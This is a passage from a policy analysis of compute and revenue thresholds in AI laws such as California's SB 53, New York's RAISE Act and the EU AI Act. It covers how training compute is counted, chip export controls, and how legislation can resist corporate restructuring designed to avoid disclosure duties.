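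The two sides also seem to want the threshold to serve different purposes. Sacks treats it as a definition of the frontier. On that view it should move with the leaders, and a tenth of today's 10^27 would be 10^26, the same as the states' figure. A legislature more worried about cheap dangerous models has a reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 or lower it, because the best methods now get more out of each operation than they did in 2023. It would then need another way to spare small developers, such as lighter duties or a test based on AI revenue or spending.

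The changes Anthropic has promised so far concern the draft's effect on state law. Hashim writes that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Critics were still attacking the compute threshold at the start of December. Congress was not close to settling it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

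## Counting the compute behind a model

Moving a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations has a predictable effect only if everyone counts operations the same way. Suppose a developer builds a model in four stages. It first trains a teacher model, then uses the teacher to generate training examples, known as synthetic data. Next, it trains the main model partly on those examples. Finally, it improves the main model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever scored well.

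| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Teacher model | 3 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 |
| Main training run | 8 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 |
| All four | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The main run alone uses 20% less compute than the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations, but the whole project uses 30% more. Whether the developer has duties in California, New York and Illinois therefore depends on which stages count under the law.

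### Measuring a single run

Even one training run needs an agreed method, because developers usually estimate the number of operations instead of counting them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do it. The first works from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure that Meta published.

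The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25, while counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct because unused parameters add no operations. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft of the guidelines, specified active parameters. The final text refers to total parameters but restricts the formula to dense models.

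The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed they actually reached. Suppose the main run in the example used 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, for 117 days. At 40% utilisation that comes to 8 × 10^25 operations. At 50%, the figure in the Commission's own worked examples, it comes to 10^26. A developer this close to a threshold has to measure utilisation, because a reasonable guess could put it on either side.

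The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would accept approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Forum's covers shortcuts in the arithmetic and the Commission's covers all the uncertainty in an estimate.

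A wide margin makes sense before training, when the developer can only estimate compute from its plans. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. After training, the developer has records of the run, so a law could reasonably demand a tighter estimate. If a 30% margin still applied, a developer could report 9 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was as high as 1.17 × 10^26.

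The Commission and the Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Otherwise, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic might appear to have halved its compute while training much the same model. Both also leave out recomputation, in which the chips repeat some calculations to save memory without improving the model's abilities.

### Which stages count

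The next table compares the two sets of guidance with SB 53, which counts the compute used for the original training run and for the developer's own later changes to the model.

| Category of compute | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Later training by the same developer | Apparently counted | Counted | Counted |
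| Private synthetic data | Not addressed | Counted, including discarded examples | Not addressed |
| Public synthetic data | Not addressed | Not counted | Not addressed |
| Training the teacher model | Not addressed | Not counted | Not addressed |
| Models combined into one | Counted if the developer trains the combination further | Counted | Not addressed separately |
| Abandoned versions and experiments | Not counted | Not counted if they only taught the staff something | Not addressed |
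| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not addressed | Not counted | Not addressed |
| Separate reward models used in training | Not addressed | Not counted | Not addressed |

Applied to the invented project, these rules give different totals.

| What the law counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Main run only | 8 × 10^25 |
| Main run and reinforcement learning, the stages SB 53 names | 9 × 10^25 |
| The same plus private synthetic data, the Commission's approach | 1 × 10^26 |
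| All four stages | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The Commission's method puts the project exactly at the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. The state laws would still not cover it, because they apply only to models trained with more than that. The main run alone uses eight times the EU's threshold, so in the EU the choice of method would matter only for a project about a tenth of the size.

SB 53 is harder to apply to synthetic data. It covers a model "trained using" a given quantity of computing power, and a regulator could argue that this includes the compute used to generate the model's synthetic training data. The developer could answer that the legislature named the later stages it wanted to count and did not name synthetic data generation. A short list of what counts and what doesn't would settle the question.

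The strongest reason to count later training is that it can make a model much more capable. If the law counted only the original run, it would treat two models differently merely because their developers split the same work differently between stages. The Commission avoids this by treating everything a provider does to a model after the main run starts as work on the same model.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A developer that generates a trillion tokens of well-chosen examples has used computing power to improve its model, though it did so before the training run began. The Commission counts the compute used to generate these examples, including any the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without generating the rest. If the answers are equally long, counting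 only the ten would understate the compute used to generate the data by 90%.

Counting the compute used to generate training data imposes a record-keeping burden. A company may generate data for one purpose, filter it months later and use parts of it in several models. Little of that data may reach the final training mix, so the compute used to generate it only roughly indicates its value. Still, developers know what they spent on chips, and a rule could let them estimate how much of that went to each dataset.

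The exemption for public synthetic data makes practical sense because the web contains a lot of AI-written text, and a developer that collects it often cannot tell which pages came from a model, let alone how much compute they took. That reasoning does not apply to data the developer generated itself, so a rule could exempt other people's public data and still count the compute used to generate the developer's own, even if the developer later published it.

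### The teacher model

The largest disputed item is the compute behind a teacher, a model whose outputs are used to train another model, the student. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* divides the compute behind a student model into three parts: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student. Policies usually count only the last. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the student's training compute would badly understate the student's capabilities.

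The Commission nevertheless excludes the teacher's training, for good reasons. A laboratory might use one teacher for ten students, and counting the teacher's 3 × 10^25 operations toward every student would make each one look larger than the family's total resources justify. If the teacher came from another company, the student's developer might not know its compute. And if the teacher is itself above the threshold, its developer already has to report on it.

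In the example, though, the teacher is well below 10^26 operations. If the law doesn't count the teacher's compute toward the student's total, neither model triggers any duty, although together they took more than 10^26 operations. The law could cover this case by counting the teacher's compute when the same developer or an affiliate trained the teacher mainly to produce the student. It could instead cover students of any teacher above the threshold, as the first version of New York's RAISE Act did for certain distilled models. That rule would be easier to administer, but it wouldn't cover the project in the example.

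### Experiments and safety tests

The Forum leaves out abandoned versions of a model because the final model contains nothing from them. The Commission likewise excludes research that contributes only through what people learn from it. A laboratory that ran fifty failed experiments before finding a good recipe spent far more than a rival that read about the recipe in a paper, but the two finished models might be equally capable. The exclusion therefore makes sense for a compute threshold that stands in for a model's capability. A trigger based on the developer's total research spending would include the experiments, since it is meant to identify companies rather than models.

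Leaving evaluations out of the compute count protects the purpose of the law. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations and wants to spend another 2 × 10^24 on testing for dangerous capabilities. If testing counted, it would put the model over the threshold, so the developer would have a reason to do less of it. Unlike testing, training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model. SB 53 counts any such fine-tuning, and so would the Commission under its general rule. Exempting safety training would require regulators to separate it from training for ability, and one run often does both.

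### When someone else modifies a model

If a bank fine-tunes a large model on its own documents, it would be odd to hold the bank responsible for all the original training. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses a modification that took more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

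If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than 10^25. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally considers a language-generating model general-purpose above 10^23 operations. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave that figure as the threshold in July 2026.

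The new provider's duties also depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it does not, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If it does, the new provider takes on the full set of duties for the modified model, including notifying the Commission and assessing the risks.

The one-third rule became much more lenient for large models between the draft and the final version. The draft used a fixed amount of compute.

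| Original model's training compute | April 2025 draft: provider above | July 2025 guidelines: provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

The Commission chose a relative indicator because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations, so a fixed threshold would catch smaller changes to larger models. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold for a "frontier" model, to modify a model trained with 10^27 without meeting the indicator.

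For models that started below the systemic-risk threshold, the draft also added the original compute to the compute used to modify them. If a company added 2 × 10^24 operations to a model of 9 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 would have made the company subject to the systemic-risk duties. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model, because the original was too small to require it. The final guidelines have no such test for modifiers. In this example, the company would not normally become a provider, because the added compute is only 22% of the original. The Commission could still designate the model if it proved as capable as the most advanced ones.

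Compute is a poor measure of some modifications. Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes very little compute, yet may change the risk more than months of extra training. Under the guidelines, such a modification could still count as significant, since the one-third threshold is only an indicator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

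California's legislature had considered a separate compute threshold for developers who modify existing models. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly analysis lists this as a second definition of a covered model.

SB 53 has no such number. It adds the original run to the modifications that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model", without specifying who must have trained the preceding model. A company might download a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of its own. If the law adds the two, the company has made a frontier model, but if it counts only the company's own work, neither the company nor the original developer has made one. *More on SB 53* objected that the bill required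 developers to publish a new transparency report for a substantially modified model but did not make clear what happens when an unaffiliated company makes the modification. SB 53 also gives no compute figure for "substantially".

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million included

Cost estimates raise the same questions. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at under $6 million. That figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of building a leading model.

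| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 was an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said the total covered only the model's official training, not earlier research and experiments on its design, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. In the later training, DeepSeek used examples from one of its own reasoning models, and the breakdown has no entry for building that model or generating the examples.

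DeepSeek openly said that its $5.6 million figure left out research costs. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final run, but a poor guide to what a company would need to spend to produce such a model from scratch. If disclosure duties depended on a cost threshold, whether that research counted could determine whether a developer was covered.

The compute threshold leaves less room for dispute in this case. The final run used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 3% of the states' threshold of 10^26, so the total would reach that threshold only if the omitted compute were about 30 times as large as the run. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, it would need to be only about twice as large, but most of the omitted research would not count toward the EU total.

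### Compute at the time of use

None of these methods counts the compute a model uses to answer its users, even though longer reasoning or repeated attempts can let it solve harder problems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging approach, and found that none of them addresses this kind of compute. The American state laws also count only the compute used for training and later modification.

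A training-compute threshold does not count the compute used to run a model after training. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens in each of 100 attempts, the answer takes 2 × 10^18 operations, or 10,000 times as many. This extra compute may let the model solve a problem that it could not solve before.

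Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that uses heavy computation when answering. These figures are illustrative, and the trade-off surely differs by task. Extra attempts help most where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

Adding up all the compute used to run a model would not solve the problem, because the total would depend on the model's popularity. If people asked the model in the example for a billion short answers a day, it would pass 10^26 operations in 500 days without becoming any more capable. To track capability, a law would need to count the compute used for a single task. It would also need to define where a task begins and ends when a model works for days, calls other programs or divides the job among several copies of itself.

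To count compute, regulators could ask cloud companies to keep records, since these companies already meter their customers' computing. But a model's use would be harder to track than its training, because a training run is a long job for one large customer, while use consists of an enormous number of small, often automated requests, some of them private. The company that runs a model may also not be the one that trained it. If the weights are public, people can run the model on their own machines, where no provider can record its use.

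Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. That rating means only that a product exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings also involve considerable judgment. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

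A simpler approach would keep the training threshold and change the tests it requires. A developer would have to test its model with as much computing per task as it lets any customer buy, and test again if it raised that limit. This would not require surveillance of users. It would not cover models too small to cross the threshold, so a law would need another trigger for them, such as their measured capability at the highest computing setting.

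### Chips built to a limit

Export controls provide the clearest case in AI of a company designing a product to fit a legal limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. The main rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

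Nvidia's A100 and newer H100 met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, and the H800 followed in 2023.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange with other chips |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 gigabytes per second |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 gigabytes per second |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 gigabytes per second |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 gigabytes per second |

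Nvidia slowed the A800's connection to other chips but left its processing speed for AI training unchanged. The company said publicly that the A800 met the government's test, so there was no need to infer the motive from a cluster of products near the threshold. This was avoidance in the sense used here, because the change was lawful and open.

The 2022 US export rule applied only to chips that reached both a computing-power threshold and a connection-speed threshold, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connections between chips, a smaller sacrifice than reducing their computing power. Slower connections are a handicap when thousands of chips work on one model, but good engineering can make up for part of it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which have the slower connections, and wrote its software to work around them.

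The Commerce Department closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data exchange and relied mainly on the processing score, which put the A800 and the H800 under the licence requirement. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, to deal with smaller chips that buyers could combine. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit, she would put it under export controls the next day.

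Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the revised rule began for a chip of its density. The government allowed sales of the H20 at first, required a licence for it in April 2025, and agreed that summer to let sales resume. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls also provide no way to stop buyers from making up for weaker chips by using more of them.

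The chip case shows how quickly a company can redesign an AI product to avoid a numerical threshold, but Nvidia had far more at stake than a developer facing a disclosure duty. In August 2022, when the government first told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 would need licences, the company warned investors that about $400 million in sales was at risk in a single quarter. Most estimates put the cost of AI disclosure rules below $1.5 million a year. Nvidia could also keep the chip's most valuable feature, whereas a developer that cuts its training compute usually gets a weaker model.

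### Whether any developer has done the same

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has sized a model to avoid a disclosure law. Nvidia announced a chip, the A800, built to stay within US export limits, but no company has announced a model built to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and no leaked training plan or official finding points to one.

The lack of evidence that developers keep models just below a compute threshold is only mildly reassuring. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to show whether a model was kept just below a threshold. But complying with the duties costs little compared with a large training run, so there is little reason to expect that many developers have tried to avoid them.

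Epoch AI reports that leading laboratories increasingly distil their models into smaller ones because these cost less to run. They would have this reason even if no law had a compute threshold, so a small model from a large laboratory is not in itself a sign of avoidance.

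## Writing rules that resist restructuring

When it writes the law, a legislature can easily close the simplest ways to avoid disclosure duties, even if few developers are trying to use them. But a rule broad enough to stop a sham structure can also catch a developer with an ordinary reason for its structure.

### Who counts as one firm

A developer can stay below a revenue threshold by booking its revenue in another company. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have allowed this because they applied the threshold to the revenue of one "person" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). A laboratory with no sales could have trained the models while a sister company sold access to them.

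The enacted law closed that route. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer must include the revenue of its affiliates, which are whoever controls it, whatever it controls, and any company with the same controller. Corporate groups can follow the rule easily because they already add up their revenue for their accounts. But it can catch the wrong party when two companies share only an owner. If an investment fund controls both a laboratory with $40 million in sales and a supermarket chain with $3 billion, the laboratory falls into the upper tier even if it receives none of the supermarkets' money. Counting only affiliates' AI revenue would exempt that laboratory, but it would also exempt one funded by a rich retailer.

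California's affiliate rule applies only to revenue. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company trains it further with another 6 × 10^25, the law does not clearly make either company a frontier developer. New York's legislature defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which gives the regulator a good argument for treating the two companies as one developer.

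SB 53 also leaves "control" undefined. Suppose a parent with $20 billion in revenue moves its model training to a laboratory with $30 million in revenue. The parent holds 40% of the laboratory's voting shares, appoints two of its seven directors and sells it most of its computing power. The laboratory then trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory is a large frontier developer if the parent controls it, and otherwise has only the lighter duties. Other areas of American law have tests for when companies belong together, but those tests give different answers.

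| Test | What it asks | Likely answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Does the parent hold more than half the votes? | No |
| Common control in banking | Does the parent hold 25% of any class of voting shares, choose most of the directors or have a controlling influence? | Yes |
| Integrated enterprise in labour law | Do the companies share operations, management, control of staff relations and ownership? | Yes if the parent's managers run the laboratory, otherwise doubtful |
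| Veil piercing in company law | Did the owner dominate the company and use it to commit a fraud or similar wrong? | Probably no |

A major investor is therefore an affiliate only if it has control, which a fund with 15% of the shares and no say in management probably lacks. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes affiliates as "potentially including major investors". This warning is reasonable, but nobody can be more definite until a court or the legislature defines "control".

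The banking test is the most useful model because it is hard to escape by selling a few shares. A parent that cut its stake to 20% would fall below the 25% line. But under rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2020, it presumes control when an investor holds at least 15% of the votes and accounts for at least 2% of the company's yearly revenue or expenses. A parent that supplies most of a laboratory's computing power would easily meet that second condition. But a cloud company that bought 15% of an independent start-up and rented it chips could also be presumed to control it. A law that borrowed the test should therefore let the start-up rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the investor has no say over what the start-up trains or releases.

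Ball and Ramakrishnan expect tests like these to catch a developer that divides its research spending among several companies, and think such splitting would be obvious among so few frontier developers. They are probably right about crude cases, such as a developer that spends $1.8 billion a year splitting into two companies that have the same chief executive and spend $900 million each. But a regulator needs legal grounds as well as a suspicion. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a case they cite for veil piercing, a New York taxi owner had allegedly divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian, because the law lets people use companies to limit their liability.

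A partly owned laboratory is harder still to judge. Cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers for ordinary commercial reasons, so people who know about a structure may still disagree about its purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers "an individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion but does not mention affiliates. An affiliate clause that defined control would settle most cases before they reached a court.

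### When a firm's status is fixed

Because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer knows its status early in the year and cannot change it before the next January by selling or postponing anything. The drawback is that a new laboratory may not enter the upper tier until two years after its first large training run.

The same rule makes the tier easy to leave. A developer with revenue of $520 million, $490 million, $530 million and $480 million in successive years would be in the tier one year and out the next. A slower exit, for example only after three consecutive years at or below $500 million, would prevent that and make it harder to leave by postponing sales. Suppose a developer sells $510 million a year. Under the present rule, it can leave for a year by postponing $10 million of sales until January. Under the three-year rule, it would have to postpone $10 million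 in the first year, $20 million in the second and $30 million in the third, because the sales it postpones each year add to the next year's revenue.

Entry into the regulated tier should stay quick, because a frontier laboratory's revenue might grow from $600 million to several billion dollars during a wait like the two years in European accounting rules or the five in French labour law.

If a developer can leave the regulated tier only after a long delay, a company that has lost its customers can be left with paperwork it can no longer afford. The law could therefore release a developer early if it no longer operates or supplies a frontier model. Permanent status would go too far. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's "once in, always in" policy for hazardous air pollutants, which ran from 1995 to 2018, a plant that exceeded the threshold when a standard first took effect had to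 keep meeting that standard, even if it later cut its emissions below the threshold. Critics complained that this removed a reason to make the cuts. Supporters feared that without the policy, a plant that had cut its emissions far below the threshold could let them rise almost to the threshold again.

A law can also count planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's test does, so that a company can't do the research first and register the following January. A company that budgets $990 million but spends $1.2 billion would be covered a year later under their test of actual spending. A start-up that plans to spend $1.1 billion but fails to raise the money would be covered with nothing to report, so its duties should end when it abandons the plan.

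SB 53 does something similar for compute by covering anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to finish it. A developer can't avoid the duties by pausing at 9 × 10^25 operations and calling the model unfinished. The regulator may have to prove what the developer intended, but large runs leave evidence such as chip reservations and training plans. A developer that abandons a run early stays in the lower tier, but this matters little because it has no frontier model to release.

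In the parent and laboratory case, the Attorney General could argue that the parent "initiated" the run if it planned and paid for it. That word may not help if the model is sold after training. A company that buys a finished model and only operates it has not trained anything, so it is not a frontier developer under SB 53. New York requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model is transferred, which informs the regulator of the sale but does not clearly bind the buyer. A legislature could transfer the duties to anyone who buys the model and offers it to the public, but it would have to give an innocent buyer, such as a company that acquires a model in a bankruptcy sale, time to write a framework.

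### One jump, several steps or a slope

A law can also weaken the incentive to restructure by making the duties rise more gradually. Suppose crossing $500 million in revenue costs a developer $10 million a year in compliance. A legislature could instead impose duties costing $2.5 million a year at $500 million in revenue, and add the same amount at $1 billion, $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

Under the earlier invented figures for how fast profit falls as a firm holds back, a developer whose profit is highest at $560 million in revenue would lose $3.6 million in profit by stopping at $500 million. It would accept that loss to save $10 million but not to save $2.5 million. The range of revenues over which developers would rather stop shrinks from $100 million to $50 million at each line, but there are now four lines.

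A third design would phase in the compliance cost at a constant rate, from nothing at $500 million of revenue to $10 million at $1.5 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue in that range would add one cent of cost. The next table compares the three designs in an imaginary industry with one firm in the middle of every $10 million revenue band.

| | One jump of $10 million | Four steps of $2.5 million | Smooth phase-in |
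|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that hold back | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Average revenue each gives up | $50 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Total revenue given up | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Total profit lost by holding back | $33 million | $17 million | $2.5 million |

Splitting the jump into four steps leaves the total revenue given up here unchanged. Each line affects half as many firms, and each firm gives up half as much on average, so the total at each of the four lines is a quarter of the original. The firms lose less profit, however, because none has to move far from its best size. In practice there are fewer developers at $2 billion than at $500 million, so moving some duties up to the higher lines would also reduce the total revenue given up.

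The lines must be far enough apart. If they were at $500 million, $520 million, $540 million and $560 million, a developer at $570 million could drop below all four by giving up $70 million in revenue. That would cost $4.9 million in profit and save $10 million, so the incentive would be almost the same as with one big jump.

Raising duties in steps is most effective at discouraging restructuring that has a fixed cost. If lawyers and duplicate accounts would cost $3 million a year, a developer just over the first revenue threshold would pay for them to avoid a $10 million duty but not a $2.5 million one. A developer with $2.2 billion in revenue, however, has crossed all four thresholds, so it would still save the full $10 million by moving its training to a company outside the affiliate rule. A law with gradual duties therefore still needs a good definition of control.

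A smooth phase-in suits only some duties. A regulator can make fees proportional to revenue, or require audits every four years, then every two, then every year, but publishing only part of a risk assessment would not be useful.

SB 53 has two tiers of duties. In a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the lower one "a more limited obligation". A baseline duty stops a developer from escaping disclosure altogether when it falls below the revenue line, and the short report costs so little that covering the wrong developer does hardly any harm. California's law has no fine for failing to file, and even a small one would make the baseline more reliable.

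The reporting schedule also affects how easily developers can avoid disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. A developer could put off a report by calling a new model a minor update. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead suggest regular disclosures on every model a company is training, storing or using, plus notice of major decisions between reports. A developer would then gain nothing by relabelling a model, though it would have to file even when little had changed.

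### Powers behind the line

Some developers that ought to be covered will fall outside the line, however carefully a legislature drafts it. The EU allows for this in *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition), which lets the Commission classify a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *Recital 111* in the same edition calls for an overall assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute used.

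Designation discourages developers from stopping just short of the threshold. It also removes any gain from splitting a company in two, because the classification applies to the model, whatever its owner's revenue. The drawback is less certainty for providers below the line. If the Commission designates the wrong model, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition requires it to wait six months and offer new reasons. An American state that adopted the idea could apply it to firms as well as models. It would then need published criteria and written reasons, as the court ruling that freed MetLife from federal supervision showed.

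A regulator cannot designate a developer it doesn't know about. New York will require privately held large developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them, or did in the previous five years. A regulator needs exactly this information to apply a control test, but only developers that accept that they are large have to file it. The laboratory in the earlier example would file nothing, because it claims that its 40% owner doesn't control it.

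The EU addresses this problem in its rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. A provider that thinks its system falls outside the category must document why before selling it, register the system, and hand over the assessment if an authority asks, according to *Article 6* in the European Commission's edition. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Parliament and the governments kept a simplified version after data protection authorities objected. The main duties for these systems start in December 2027, so nobody knows yet how honestly providers will explain their reasons.

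A frontier AI law could ask for a similar statement from any developer above 10^26 operations with more than, say, $250 million in revenue. The developer would state its revenue, its affiliates, its largest owners and suppliers, and why it is outside the upper tier. A developer with a weak argument would have to put it in writing or lie, and lying is easier to punish than saying nothing. At 40 hours of work and $395 an hour, the statement would cost $15,800. The requirement would create a small notch at $250 million, but with the invented figures, only developers within about $4 million of that line would hold down their revenue to avoid it.

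Some developers do intend to stay below a threshold, and the US Clean Air Act makes that kind of commitment enforceable for polluters. The Act classifies a plant as a "major source" according to how much it could emit, often with a threshold of 100 tons of a pollutant a year. A plant that would emit 150 tons by running all year (8,760 hours) can accept an enforceable limit of 5,000 hours, which lowers its potential emissions to about 86 tons and makes it a "synthetic minor" source. It must then keep records, and it breaks the law if it exceeds the limit.

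A compute rule could work the same way. Suppose a developer reserves 30,000 chips for 120 days, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at normal utilisation, but says that it will use only three quarters of them for one model. The law could presume that the developer will cross 10^26 operations unless it accepts a binding cap, verified through the cloud company's records. That would stop developers from declaring a plan to stay below the threshold and then exceeding it. The developer would lose the freedom to extend a promising run at short notice, and an honest one might exceed its cap through a counting error. A short period in which to report the excess and join the tier without a fine would protect developers who make such errors. Caps make sense only for triggers that track danger, since a promise to keep revenue below $500 million, for example, would not make anyone safer.

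Finally, a law can punish structures that exist only to avoid it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. SB 53 has no such clause. The EU's high-risk rules come close to one. Under *Article 80* in the European Commission's edition, a provider that misclassifies a system to get around the requirements faces a fine. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidelines would also judge an agentic system, one that carries out tasks by itself, as a whole, so a provider could not avoid the rules by dividing it into parts that would each qualify for an exception.

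A penalty deters avoidance only if it is large compared with the saving. New York charges large developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file a disclosure statement. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than some estimates of the cost of complying, though the Attorney General can also seek larger penalties. If a company saves $1.5 million a year by restructuring to avoid the rules, and the regulator has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $3 million for each year of avoidance to make the restructuring unprofitable on average.

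Proving a purpose is hard, and a clause that depends on purpose could deter companies with good reasons for a joint venture. A regulator could reduce that risk by ruling in advance on a proposed structure if the companies disclose all of it. The ruling would protect them as long as the facts stayed the same.

### Who may move the line

Companies adapt to a definition once they have had time to study it, so someone has to be able to revise it. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. It has to consider

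- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that it will be covered
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

These criteria favour plain numbers over judgments about control or purpose. They do not require the department to consider whether developers are restructuring to stay outside the regulated tier, but it could do so under its duty to assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the recommendations might include a model's capabilities as well as compute and revenue.

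The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer", within limits. The Attorney General would have had to weigh the same five matters, and could not have brought in developers that were less well resourced or significantly behind the frontier. If those developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General would have had to propose a remedy to the legislature. Without the power to redefine the term, closing even an obvious gap in the affiliate rule requires a new statute.

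New York's regulator has more discretion. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the final law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may adopt rules to implement the Act and can consider additional reporting requirements. The text does not expressly let it change the $500 million or 10^26 figures. But the office could plausibly explain what "control" means, and the department already supervises banks, so it would know the banking test well.

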